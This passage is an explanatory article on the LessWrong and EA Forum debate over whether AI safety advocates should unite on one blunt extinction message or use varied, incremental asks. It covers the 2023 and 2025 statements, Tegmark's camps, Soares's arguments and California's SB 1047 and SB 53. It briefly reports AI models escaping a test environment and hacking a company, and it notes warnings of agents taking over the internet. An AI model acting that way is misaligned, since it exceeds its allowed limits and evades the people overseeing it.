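# The LessWrong and EA Forum debate over whether AI safety advocates should share one message

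## What the argument is about

AI safety advocates try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by persuading lawmakers, companies and the public. Many of them fear most that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that it will escape human control and kill everyone. Since 2023 they have disagreed openly about how to talk about this. Some want everyone to state the danger of extinction plainly and to stop making small requests. That would take message discipline, in which advocates agree to repeat the same few points and not to contradict one another in public. Others prefer different messengers for different audiences, or want cautious policy people to avoid "doomer" language. (A doomer, usually and often with hostility, means someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity.) Much of the argument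 has taken place on two web forums with overlapping readers. LessWrong formed around an interest in human reasoning and its errors, and users of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

A few organisations come up often in the debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, worked for many years on the theory of safe AI and now argues for an international halt. Conjecture is a London AI company whose leaders have accused colleagues of lying by hiding their fears. ControlAI is a campaign group that warns legislators directly about the risk of human extinction. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that holds protests and wants a pause on the most capable systems.

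### Two statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories. It also lists the heads of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contains no request for a law, a pause or a new agency. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to "open up discussion" and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

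The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation whose president is the MIT professor Max Tegmark, released a different kind of statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists signatories from well outside computer science, such as the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, and its later list shows 134,015. Tegmark wrote that he had personally invited the head of every US frontier lab (a company building the most capable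 models) and that none chose to sign.

The statements suggest that people unite behind a vague message but divide over a specific ask, meaning an action that an advocate requests of a lawmaker, company or voter. The comparison is loose, because the statements came out nearly two and a half years apart, with commercial competition in between, and different organisations collected the signatures. The 2025 text was also not very specific, and some people refused to sign it for that reason. A LessWrong commenter who works at OpenAI objected that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, or on how working towards it differs from developing AI in general. The commenter also expected a ban to push the work into secrecy. The policy writer Dean Ball thought the statement silly, because any workable version of it "would not feel nice to sign". Tegmark answered that people were right to call for a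 ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

In a third text, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. The request is specific, yet Amodei signed it, as did Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credited the letter's reach partly to wording that separated preparing to slow down from slowing down now. Fortune (2026) likewise described tools for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary". The request does not yet commit any signatory's employer to anything. The heads of the labs seem to have withheld their signatures in 2025 more because of how much the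 request would have required of them than because it was precise.

### Tegmark's two camps and the replies

Tegmark wanted the 2025 statement to sort people into two camps, which he described the same week in a LessWrong post, "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?" Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically think that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country should therefore build it first. Camp B says "don't race", because the result would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Tegmark added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those that medicines must meet before sale.

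Tegmark did not claim that a person's employer determines which camp they belong to. Someone at a top company had told him he wasn't signing only because he feared for his career, and Tegmark offered to hold such signatures until enough colleagues had promised theirs. His larger complaint was that most people, including senior decision-makers, think a person is simply for or against AI. The 2023 statement did not show the difference between the two camps, because people from both had signed it.

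Raemon, a LessWrong user, agreed that the distinction is real but disliked how it was presented. Raemon worried that a title asking readers which side they are on would encourage them to join one and further entrench the factions. Another commenter warned that in the United States, doubt about human-caused climate change grew even as the evidence mounted, because the question had become a matter of identity. This commenter reasoned that advocates of caution have strong arguments but are few, so they do better in a discussion than in a fight. A third participant doubted the comparison because most countries treat climate change as a bipartisan issue and, in this participant's view, problems of implementation have mattered far more than polarisation. The exchange relied mostly on American opinion, which is weak evidence for a rule about an international campaign.

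Other readers wanted a sharper division between the camps. One praised the statement for breaking up a "conflationary alliance", a coalition whose members seem to agree only because they use the same phrase for opposed aims. Here the phrase is "AI safety", which covers both people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who want to build it carefully. If the first group is right, the second group's project would kill everyone. The commenter thought it necessary to tell the second group so, without calling them immoral. Another user, TsviBT, went further and compared Camp A to the statisticians who disputed that smoking causes cancer. TsviBT argued that describing such people as holding a nuanced view misses the fact that they have taken a side in a conflict.

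The two camps leave no obvious place for a position that at least one reader held, with some annoyance. This reader thought that advocates should try for "great global coordination" while investing in safety in case it fails, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. These views are consistent, but Camp B disputes the last one, because a developer that won't stop until its rivals do is racing in the meantime. Raemon noticed that Camp B also includes two different groups, people who might never want superintelligence and people who want it once it is safe. Several replies argued that both groups would recommend the same thing until a moratorium exists, so the difference can wait.

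It is hard to say how many people hold each position. On the EA Forum's copy of the post, one commenter concluded with dismay that the bulk of effective altruism belongs to Camp A. Another answered with a poll of forum users about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Of the 39 people who voted, 13% wanted nobody ever to build it, 26% wanted some form of pause now, 21% wanted a pause after a particular event or threshold, and 5% wanted to accelerate in a safe US lab. The first commenter replied that the voters did not include the large donors and institutions, which have the money and influence.

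In *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, posted on LessWrong within days of Tegmark's post, a self-described alignment pessimist (someone who expects it to be very hard to give an AI the goals its makers intend) proposed sorting plans instead of people. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Which plan a person works on depends on how dangerous they think the race is and how achievable an agreement seems, and people working on one plan can be glad that others are working on the other. The writer also believed, without giving figures, that Plan 2 receives far more money. If so, even people who place more hope in Plan 2 could think that extra effort on Plan 1 would do more good.

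The writer gave a social explanation for why so many people who work on Plan 2 hesitate to say publicly that Plan 1 would be good. In this account, sincere workers on Plan 2 ("Type 2" people) often share a community with "Type 3" people, who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they will be the safest. Type 2 people pick up the reluctance of those around them, and Tegmark's question could push them closer to Type 3. This is a conjecture about other people's motives. A commenter who had talked with such researchers reported that several had followed the whole argument for why alignment is hard and, apparently in good faith, did not find it convincing.

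Another commenter denied that the plans are independent, arguing that if many safety experts work only on Plan 2, the public will infer that the risks are manageable. People who want to race could then ask why these experts are not calling for a stop, if the danger is as great as the pessimists say. On this account, an advocate's choice of work is part of the message, whatever the advocate says. The argument gives researchers a reason to say publicly that they would welcome an agreement, which is much easier than changing jobs, but it does not show that anyone should leave technical research.

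### Diagnosis, ask and tone

Advocates who argue about "the message" may mean the diagnosis (what the problem is, for example that superintelligence could kill everyone), the ask (what they want done about it), or the tone (how blunt, alarmed or certain they sound). A movement could make any one of these uniform and leave the others free. The 2023 statement fixed a diagnosis and left the ask open. The 2025 statement did almost the opposite, with a fixed ask and room beside each name for up to 600 characters of the signatory's own reasons.

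Nate Soares of MIRI used that freedom to call the race "suicidal" and to reject a public veto over progress, despite the clause about public buy-in. A LessWrong commenter who had signed in 2023 would not sign in 2025 because of much the same worry about deciding such things by poll or vote.

People who agree on the problem often disagree about what to ask for, and those who say "slow down" can now disagree as much as those who said "AI safety" did in 2023. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay warning that AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months, and calling for slower development. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed it within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) contrasts their position with that of Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Amodei wants democracies to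 slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), his proposals range from outside evaluators with office badges and company laptops to an international "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

Arguments about other matters can also hide a shared diagnosis. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted a conversation about the philosopher Will MacAskill that he had with Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris had thought Bensinger's account of MacAskill was a dishonest or careless caricature. He came to think that Bensinger honestly hadn't realised that MacAskill fears an AI takeover and wants regulation to help prevent it.

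People can also make the same demand while agreeing on little else. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign by online video creators, uses the slogan "We demand one thing: slow down AI." The Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the creators' signatures to lawmakers. One creator signed because AI models had escaped a test environment and hacked a real company. Another wanted to protect the environment, and another to fight misinformation. A coalition like this can grow quickly, but it can also be divided, because a government could satisfy the signatory who cares about misinformation with a measure that does nothing about extinction.

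People who agree on nearly everything else disagree about tone. Soares called the request in the July 2026 letter "pretty decent" but the letter as a whole "softpedaling". He objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", which he thought presented a likely catastrophe as a good thing that needs a little extra care. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence but defended the published one, because the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

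They disagree partly about the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without losing standing. An incremental ask, in which someone who thinks much more is needed requests a modest measure such as safety reports, usually falls inside the window. Demanding a halt may widen the window, or may discredit everyone associated with the speaker. Shlegeris, who defends the value of moderate work, calls people who seek cheap safety measures within the present system moderates, and people who seek costly restrictions such as a halt radicals, though some advocates reject the labels. Students of social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for a change in support for a movement's moderate wing caused by its radical wing. The effect can increase or reduce that support, and advocates who want everyone to speak bluntly disagree with those who want distance from the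 blunt speakers partly about which to expect.

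## The case for one plain message and against asking for less

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture accused much of the AI safety community of lying. Their post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, sets out a line of reasoning that they said they had heard from too many people who worry about AI:

1. It would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) stopped, but that isn't feasible.
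2. I will therefore argue for something feasible, even though it isn't ideal.
3. If I admit to an extreme belief or back an unrealistic policy, people will take me less seriously on the feasible one.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour rejected the last step. They argued that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the intention. They thought many safety people privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped AGI progress, and that without a stop there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. In their view, these same people publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that promoted such policies, had described them as a "pragmatic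 middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

They also thought the tactic was bad strategy. When they argued for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Advocates who keep quiet about wanting a halt could create that impression. Suppose ten advocates visit the same legislator over a year. Seven favour a halt, but only two say so, and the other five ask for safety reports. A legislator who takes them all at their word would infer 20% support for a halt, when the true figure is 70%. The two then look like a fringe, so the next person who agrees with them risks more by saying so. Yet each of the five may have been right that speaking up alone would achieve little, since it would have raised apparent support only to 30%.

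This is a coordination problem, and Leahy and Alfour proposed that leading organizations solve it by speaking first. ARC and Open Philanthropy, which was the main funder of AI safety work at the time, would announce that all AGI progress should stop. Safety staff at the labs would then repeat the message, followed by the lab leaders who agreed with it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *AI #35* (2023) quoted Joe Collman making a milder version of the point. Collman thought a stop was much less likely if most influential people didn't know that experts would ideally choose one. The commenter had often heard that pragmatists in AI policy supported strong regulation and would say so when the time was right. The commenter thought that time had come, since Hinton and Bengio were already warning of extinction, but saw pragmatists dismissing ambitious ideas instead.

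### Do the silent allies exist?

In the invented example, seven of the ten really favour a halt, but several people replied that the real numbers are different. One commenter, who was friendly with many of the people being criticised, thought well-designed scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them. Someone who believes that can honestly oppose an immediate halt.

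Leahy and Alfour had singled out Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, as "the loudest silence". A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that Christiano had just published a direct answer. Christiano thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware could reduce the risk significantly if the world were united behind it. But the world was not united, and he was less sure about pausing large training runs only in the West while chip production continued. AI might then advance faster once the pause ended, because more hardware would be available, and some development might move to countries with laxer rules. It is hard to say whether Christiano belongs among the seven. A legislator who counted everyone like him as a supporter of a halt would also be misinformed, because they would overestimate support for one.

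Other readers objected to the word "lying". One said that people aren't lying when they don't mention that they take iron supplements, and asked why an ordinary person would have a duty to announce that they wish AI progress would stop. An EA Forum commenter would have accepted "mislead", but argued that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. A person who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference elsewhere.

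The wage example is a good reply to the claim that incremental asks are dishonest in themselves, but it is a weaker defence of an advocate who never mentions the $20. Most legislators can guess that a campaigner for $15 would happily take more, but they have no similar reason to guess that someone who requests annual safety reports expects human extinction. A LessWrong commenter suggested that organisations could state both what they ideally want and what they are currently pushing for. That would answer most of Leahy and Alfour's complaint without requiring anyone to give up an incremental ask.

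The most detailed support for the accusation came from a commenter who disputed its framing. After talking to policy people while evaluating grants, the commenter guessed that many of them worried most about an AI takeover but spoke to officials about AI-designed bioweapons, a danger they also thought was real and found easier to defend. The commenter wouldn't call this lying unless they also gave a misleading answer to a direct question. A reply offered a possible example from a Senate hearing. When a senator asked how much risk AGI posed, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, answered "I don't know" and went on to recommend audits and controls on computing power. The replier believed Matheny was more worried than his answer suggested. Another commenter found the answer disappointing but thought it a stretch to call it a lie. Nobody in the exchange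 produced evidence of Matheny's private view.

Even sympathetic readers mostly wanted the post to make its point without insulting people. In habryka and Alfour's *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, habryka, who helps run LessWrong, recalled thinking that the post was clumsy but that no one else was making its points. Alfour agreed that he could have expressed it better. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ accepted that people who withhold their full beliefs make honesty harder for others, but found the "lying" and "cowardice" framing off. OliviaJ used to say much the same as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington.

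### Soares on courage

Nate Soares made a more practical version of the argument in June 2025, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Soares was about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book written with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and thought that people in AI policy were being far too timid. Soares used "courage" to describe what advocates say, not their tone. An advocate can politely tell a senator that the senator doesn't have to agree, offer to explain the reasons later, and meanwhile work with the senator where their interests overlap, but should still say what they think the main problem is. Saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" meets that standard, while a remark about terrorists and bioweapons doesn't if the speaker is really worried about superintelligence.

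In the comments Soares broke the argument into numbered claims. The first is that people who fear the race to superintelligence often talk about something else, perhaps because they expect it to go down better. The second is that this is a grave mistake, for several reasons:

- The substitute topics are often no more palatable than the real one.
- Time spent on them is time not spent on the main danger.
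- They confuse listeners who are trying to understand the situation.
- They can turn possible allies into opponents, when those people would agree about superintelligence but dislike the milder proposal.
- Listeners notice that the speaker is holding something back.

Soares's third claim is that people feel uncomfortable saying something far from the consensus, and mistake that discomfort for a prediction that others will react badly. Someone who speaks up with obvious embarrassment isn't fairly testing how others would receive the idea.

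To support the claim about palatability, Soares described a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and might begin within three years. A commenter who had spent about a year at PauseAI Global told a similar story about the public. The plan had been to recruit people for any reason and persuade them about extinction risk later. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does, including protests about narrower matters such as a company's broken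 promises.

Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for the book, and he was fairly open about how the authors got it. They wrote to famous people they didn't know, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few answered. Most of the people they approached who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some of those officials praised the book privately. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the people they had a slight personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, gave solid endorsements.

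Five out of seven is an impressive rate for a book with that title, and it shows that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt diagnosis. But seven is a small number, the authors chose whom to ask, and nobody sent a hedged version to a comparable group to see whether it did worse. Policy advocates most need to persuade elected officials, and in June 2025 none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public.

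Buck Shlegeris agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their views, but thought they shouldn't treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious, because listeners may then wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots and keep their real objections to themselves. Shlegeris also credited the new openness in Washington almost entirely to better AI. Soares answered that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates who had been briefing Congress all along caused some of the later change. AI improved and advocates grew bolder over the same period, so both explanations fit.

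### What California's two bills show

Soares and Shlegeris disagreed most concretely about SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares wrote that it "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", which somewhat understates the bill. According to *The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy*, it would also have required third-party audits and created new liability for companies.

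While friends were drafting the bill, Soares advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for strong, enforceable regulation. After the veto, one of the drafters concluded that this advice had been dead wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if they had watered it down a little more. Soares drew the opposite lesson from how national politicians talked about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz warned that it would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance warned that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares inferred that they saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry and had never heard the argument about extinction. Soares thought they could hardly be blamed, because people who believe everyone is about to die don't normally ask for an annual report. This is the most direct version of the claim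 that small requests confuse legislators, who judge the size of a problem by how much they are asked to do about it.

Soares admitted that each side could interpret the veto as support for what it already believed. The drafter later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder. A blunt message might not have worked in 2023, even though it worked in 2025.

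Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and venture capitalists who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have, and Shlegeris thought they had probably persuaded Newsom. A more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. Soares replied that the advice had been to build the bill openly around the extinction threat, not just to add restrictions to the existing one. Soares remembered telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, but allowed that the memory might be hindsight. So the two may not have disagreed much about the chances of passing a stronger bill. Shlegeris thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, while Soares thought its effect had been somewhere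 between nothing and real harm, because it suggested that safety reports could more or less solve the problem.

California then passed a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls it a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and that it protects whistleblowers. Edwards (2025), in *California’s newly signed AI law*, notes that it doesn't require safety testing and has weaker enforcement than SB 1047 would have had. Newsom's office announced it under the title *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), which is far from what Soares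 advises.

The comparison is unusually close, because Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills and Newsom decided on both. It supports the drafter's guess that a weaker bill could pass. It also fits Shlegeris's view that industry was the obstacle, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and cited the lessons of SB 1047. But the strength of the bill wasn't all that had changed. Newsom had set up an expert working group in his veto message, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the group's work helped lay the groundwork for SB 53. There would have been no veto message without the more ambitious bill, so the failure of the large request may have helped the small one. SB 53 also differs from SB 1047 mainly in what it demands of companies. Its success is therefore evidence that legislators and governors accept smaller requests more readily.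 It isn't evidence about whether the same modest bill would have failed if its supporters had talked about extinction.

### What "stop" would mean

Some people who share much of Soares's diagnosis won't say "this is ridiculous and should stop", because they fear some of the ways it could stop. One commenter, who puts the risk nearer 25% than 90%, could imagine many futures that a "stop" coalition would make much worse, and wanted to know what the coalition would do before backing it. The commenter compared the coalition to leftists in Iran who said the Shah's regime had to end. In the commenter's view, they were right about the regime, but their slogan was a poor guide because very different governments could have followed.

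Another participant replied that people with such reservations often communicate something they don't believe. In this account, they privately think the situation is crazy and would stop it if they safely could, but outsiders hear that stopping is naive and that the preferred plan is to carry on with some safeguards. The first commenter admitted doing this and now tries to add that "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this".

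A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post argued instead that AI researchers should say clearly that there is a catastrophic risk, but needn't call for a pause that they consider bad policy. The commenter drew a comparison with climate change, where they thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that the risk was real, but pressure on those scientists to endorse cuts in economic growth had done substantial harm. They gave no evidence for this account of the climate campaign. Still, the distinction between stating a risk and endorsing a policy matters for anyone who wants a single message, because honesty alone won't get people who sincerely disagree about what to do to ask for the same thing.

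### Two calls for coordination

Soares's advice to state concerns without shame can't fully produce a shared diagnosis either. One of the first replies to him came from someone who strongly agreed with the advice but didn't believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. This person would say with equal confidence that there is a real threat and that society should do more about it. If all advocates took Soares's advice, legislators would hear several different sincere messages.

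In 2026 an EA Forum user asked for more unity than that. The user had received nine emails about AI safety in one week, averaging 2,699 words, and thought that almost nobody outside the field would read such emails. The user thought the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book was the kind of line that gets people's attention, but that the safety community then "killed all the momentum" by explaining that matters weren't so simple and that many scenarios turn out fine. The user wanted all advocates to start by saying that AI is terrifying and that stopping it is urgent. They could go back to caveats once the public was engaged and a pause or a shutdown of the labs had become an ordinary thing to discuss.

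The user didn't show that the book had momentum, or that hedging by its allies stopped it. The proposal also conflicts with the rest of this case. The user accepted that engaging content "exaggerates" and "oversimplifies", and a person who puts the risk at 25% could join in only by sounding surer than they are. Leahy and Alfour would have to call that lying, and Soares told people not to pretend that something is obvious to them when it isn't.

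In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argues that the first step is "to collectively agree on the problem". Someone at CeSIA had given the reason in an earlier forum comment, which was that many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions. In the 2026 post, the head of CeSIA adds that a policy is brittle if officials adopt it without understanding why, because nobody in the office can defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

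The author had watched about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" that AI must not cross, prepare a joint submission to an international consultation. The organisations wanted it to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials would dismiss the whole letter if it named a risk the officials doubted. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA pushed for two weeks to change this, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. The author thought the others had made a defensible bet, and still wouldn't always be as blunt as possible in a first meeting. CeSIA had itself removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which the author now considers a mistake.

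Once advocates agree on the problem, the CeSIA head wants them to move towards a common ask. Industry lobbyists have an easier job because they all want less regulation. The model is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to demand a ban and won a Nobel Peace Prize. For AI, the demand might be specific red lines or an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the CeSIA head suspects that which demand advocates choose matters less than agreeing on one. People who think the wrong kind of halt could do harm would have to concede a lot. An advocate who had tried to coordinate American groups told the earlier CeSIA commenter that such talks had been somewhat helpful, but that organisations with different funders, principles and interests don't drop their own projects because they have learned about one another's.

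## The case for separate messages and varied messengers

Some advocates doubt that a common message would help, even if every organisation agreed to repeat it. Someone arguing with engineers inside an AI company has a different job from someone protesting outside it, and may need different words.

### What moderates would lose

Shlegeris (2025) argued in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that such work is good for a person's thinking. He looks for precautions that AI companies could take on a small safety budget, and for ways to get them to increase that budget a little. That means persuading company staff who know a lot about AI and notice when he bluffs or makes a flawed argument. Campaigners for a halt mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and won't listen unless something catches their attention. In Shlegeris's experience, many such campaigners spend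 their days thinking about what is persuasive, feel little pressure to be careful, and end up as "soldiers for their side".

This argument is about how people think, and Shlegeris didn't present it as one about message discipline, but several of the advantages would disappear if moderates had to repeat a movement's lines. He can include every caveat an argument needs, because caveats don't put this audience off. He can criticize people harshly in private when they need to hear it, and he doesn't have to work with activists who are only temporary allies. He sees these advantages without having a high opinion of the companies, which he described as full of intelligent and often well-meaning people, and still "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

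Readers replied that the same audience can distort a moderate's thinking. Company staff will catch a technical mistake, but they won't challenge an assumption they share, and someone who spends years answering their objections may come to accept their view of what is possible. People also find it hard to believe that their friends are doing something terrible. Shlegeris had already conceded that moderates can become too friendly to the companies. Another commenter thought the problem was limited, because moderates mostly deal with safety researchers, who generally aren't the ones doing harm.

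One reader compared the post to advice to look for your keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Physicists get most of the same benefits to a greater degree, but that doesn't make physics the right way to prevent a catastrophe. Moderates may have chosen easier questions, since it is easier to find out what a company could cheaply do than how to change the way governments handle AI. Someone who disputed this later retracted about half of the objection, but still thought both groups need to know things like how fast AI will progress.

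Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the moderates' record. He wrote that people around Open Philanthropy had once expected AGI around 2050 and put the risk at 5%, because such numbers sounded reasonable to the people they spent time with. Commenters corrected some details, and he accepted the corrections. Shlegeris answered that hardly anyone was pressing companies for specific safety measures in 2020, so Yudkowsky's examples weren't what he meant by moderate work. Another commenter pointed out that a person can use moderate methods without holding moderate beliefs. That seems right, and it describes Shlegeris fairly well.

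The labels annoyed people too. One reader couldn't think of a time they would be happy to be called a radical. Another thought the word implies that someone overestimates the danger, because few people would call it radical to stop a technology that everyone agreed was about to kill them. Readers suggested "marginalists", "reformers" and "revolutionaries" among the replacements. Shlegeris had warned at the top of the post that his categories were "probably kind of dumb/misleading", and he later said he had written the post in about 20 minutes and should have taken longer.

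One commenter agreed with Shlegeris about the danger to activists' thinking, but thought the case for taking extinction seriously is unusually strong, so activists should be able to win while telling only the truth. Another reader imagined a PauseAI donor who still cares whether well-informed opponents consider them well informed. Such a donor would keep many of the benefits Shlegeris described, which suggests that those benefits depend on habits as well as on the choice of audience.

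Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, had raised a similar worry about the whole community during the 2023 debate over a pause. He described one future in which AI safety becomes the place where the best young machine learning researchers go to talk about models, and when the public demands regulation, plenty of competent people are ready to run it. In the other, AI safety comes to resemble the environmental movement, reaching more people but driving away experts. Activists tell researchers that they are "worse than Hitler", as had happened to a friend of Ngo's, and obstruct useful alignment research much as some environmentalists obstruct nuclear power. The resulting regulations have many gaps. Ngo thought that campaigning for a pause could push the community towards this second future, although he too wanted AI development to slow down and didn't ask anyone to stop campaigning.

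Ngo admitted that both pictures were caricatures, and a commenter showed that the same kind of contrast could support the opposite conclusion just as well. In the commenter's version, the researchers make progress too slowly and speed up the race by drawing talented people into it, while the movement builds a broad coalition and wins national laws, as environmentalists did when they helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo agreed that he was appealing to intuition, and said that people disagreed more about culture than about policy. Inventing two futures doesn't establish which is more likely. Ngo's anecdotes support a narrower concern, that a movement that insults machine learning researchers will have fewer of them on its side when it needs them.

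### Guilt by association

Moderates have a more immediate reason to avoid "doomer" language. Suppose a policy analyst asks a senator's office to support safety tests a week after a campaigner said on television that AI will kill everyone. A lobbyist who opposes the tests could call the analyst a doomer instead of answering her arguments.

tlevin, in *tlevin's shortform*, thought that AI policy people relied too much on the picture of the Overton window, and too little on models in which a radical proposal makes "you, your allies, and your ideas look unreasonable". A successful minor change, by contrast, is hard to reverse and leaves less to ask for next time. tlevin's impression was that the more effective people in Washington look for small wins of this kind, instead of stating an ideal and then making concessions, but tlevin knew of little systematic evidence on either side. A participant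 in the discussion added that large demands also tend to be procedurally complicated. Someone who wants a new agency to license AI training has to know much more to avoid looking foolish than someone who wants to adjust an existing law.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that MIRI and PauseAI have already done some of this damage, and that the doomer stereotype comes partly from how their people really behave. He often hears from people who were put off by MIRI but took the risk seriously after reading him. He also suggests that Amodei's writing about the dangers can sound strange because Amodei is trying to warn readers while signalling that he isn't "one of those MIRI people". Shlegeris doubted this explanation, writing that Amodei's main audience has never heard of MIRI and simply finds it implausible that AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years.

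*You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* (Davidmanheim, 2026) compares the problem to "Defund the Police". Activists adopted that slogan in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. They thought a maximal demand would make moving some police money to social services look moderate. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called "defund" an "excellent choice", because "reallocate" hadn't started a national conversation. Republicans then attributed the slogan to every Democrat, and moderate Democrats spent two years disowning a position most of them had never held. By Davidmanheim's account, the slogan was unpopular even among Black voters who strongly supported the policies behind it.

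The comparison is inexact because, according to Davidmanheim, the leaders of the police campaign openly intended their slogan to widen the Overton window, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mean their book's title literally. But their sincerity wouldn't protect moderates, because opponents can quote a sincere claim as easily as a tactical one. Careful wording by the moderates wouldn't protect them either, since most moderate Democrats had never endorsed defunding the police and their opponents attached it to them anyway. If the same happens with AI, moderates will gain little from a separate message and will avoid these attacks only if the radicals keep quiet.

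Holly Elmore, an American campaigner for a pause, argued in 2023 that radicals help moderates. She drew on her earlier work in animal welfare, where the Humane League targets the meat producer Tyson Foods in social media campaigns, while the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrates Tyson's investment in a start-up. More radical activists break into factory farms to film the animals. In her experience, institutions may be more willing to deal with moderate animal advocates when radical vegans are around, and companies more readily make voluntary commitments when refusing would bring worse publicity. She accepted that uncouth newcomers might upset relationships in Washington, but thought one advocate's behaviour would reflect less on the others as more people formed their own opinions about AI.

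Davidmanheim also cites the animal movement, but as a failure, because decades of billboards and thrown paint haven't made eating meat unacceptable. Both could be right, since one is judging company practices and the other public attitudes. A company may improve its farms to get rid of protesters while its customers go on eating as before. That is more encouraging for a moderate who wants an AI company to run more tests than for a campaigner who wants the public to reject superintelligence altogether.

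### Different audiences

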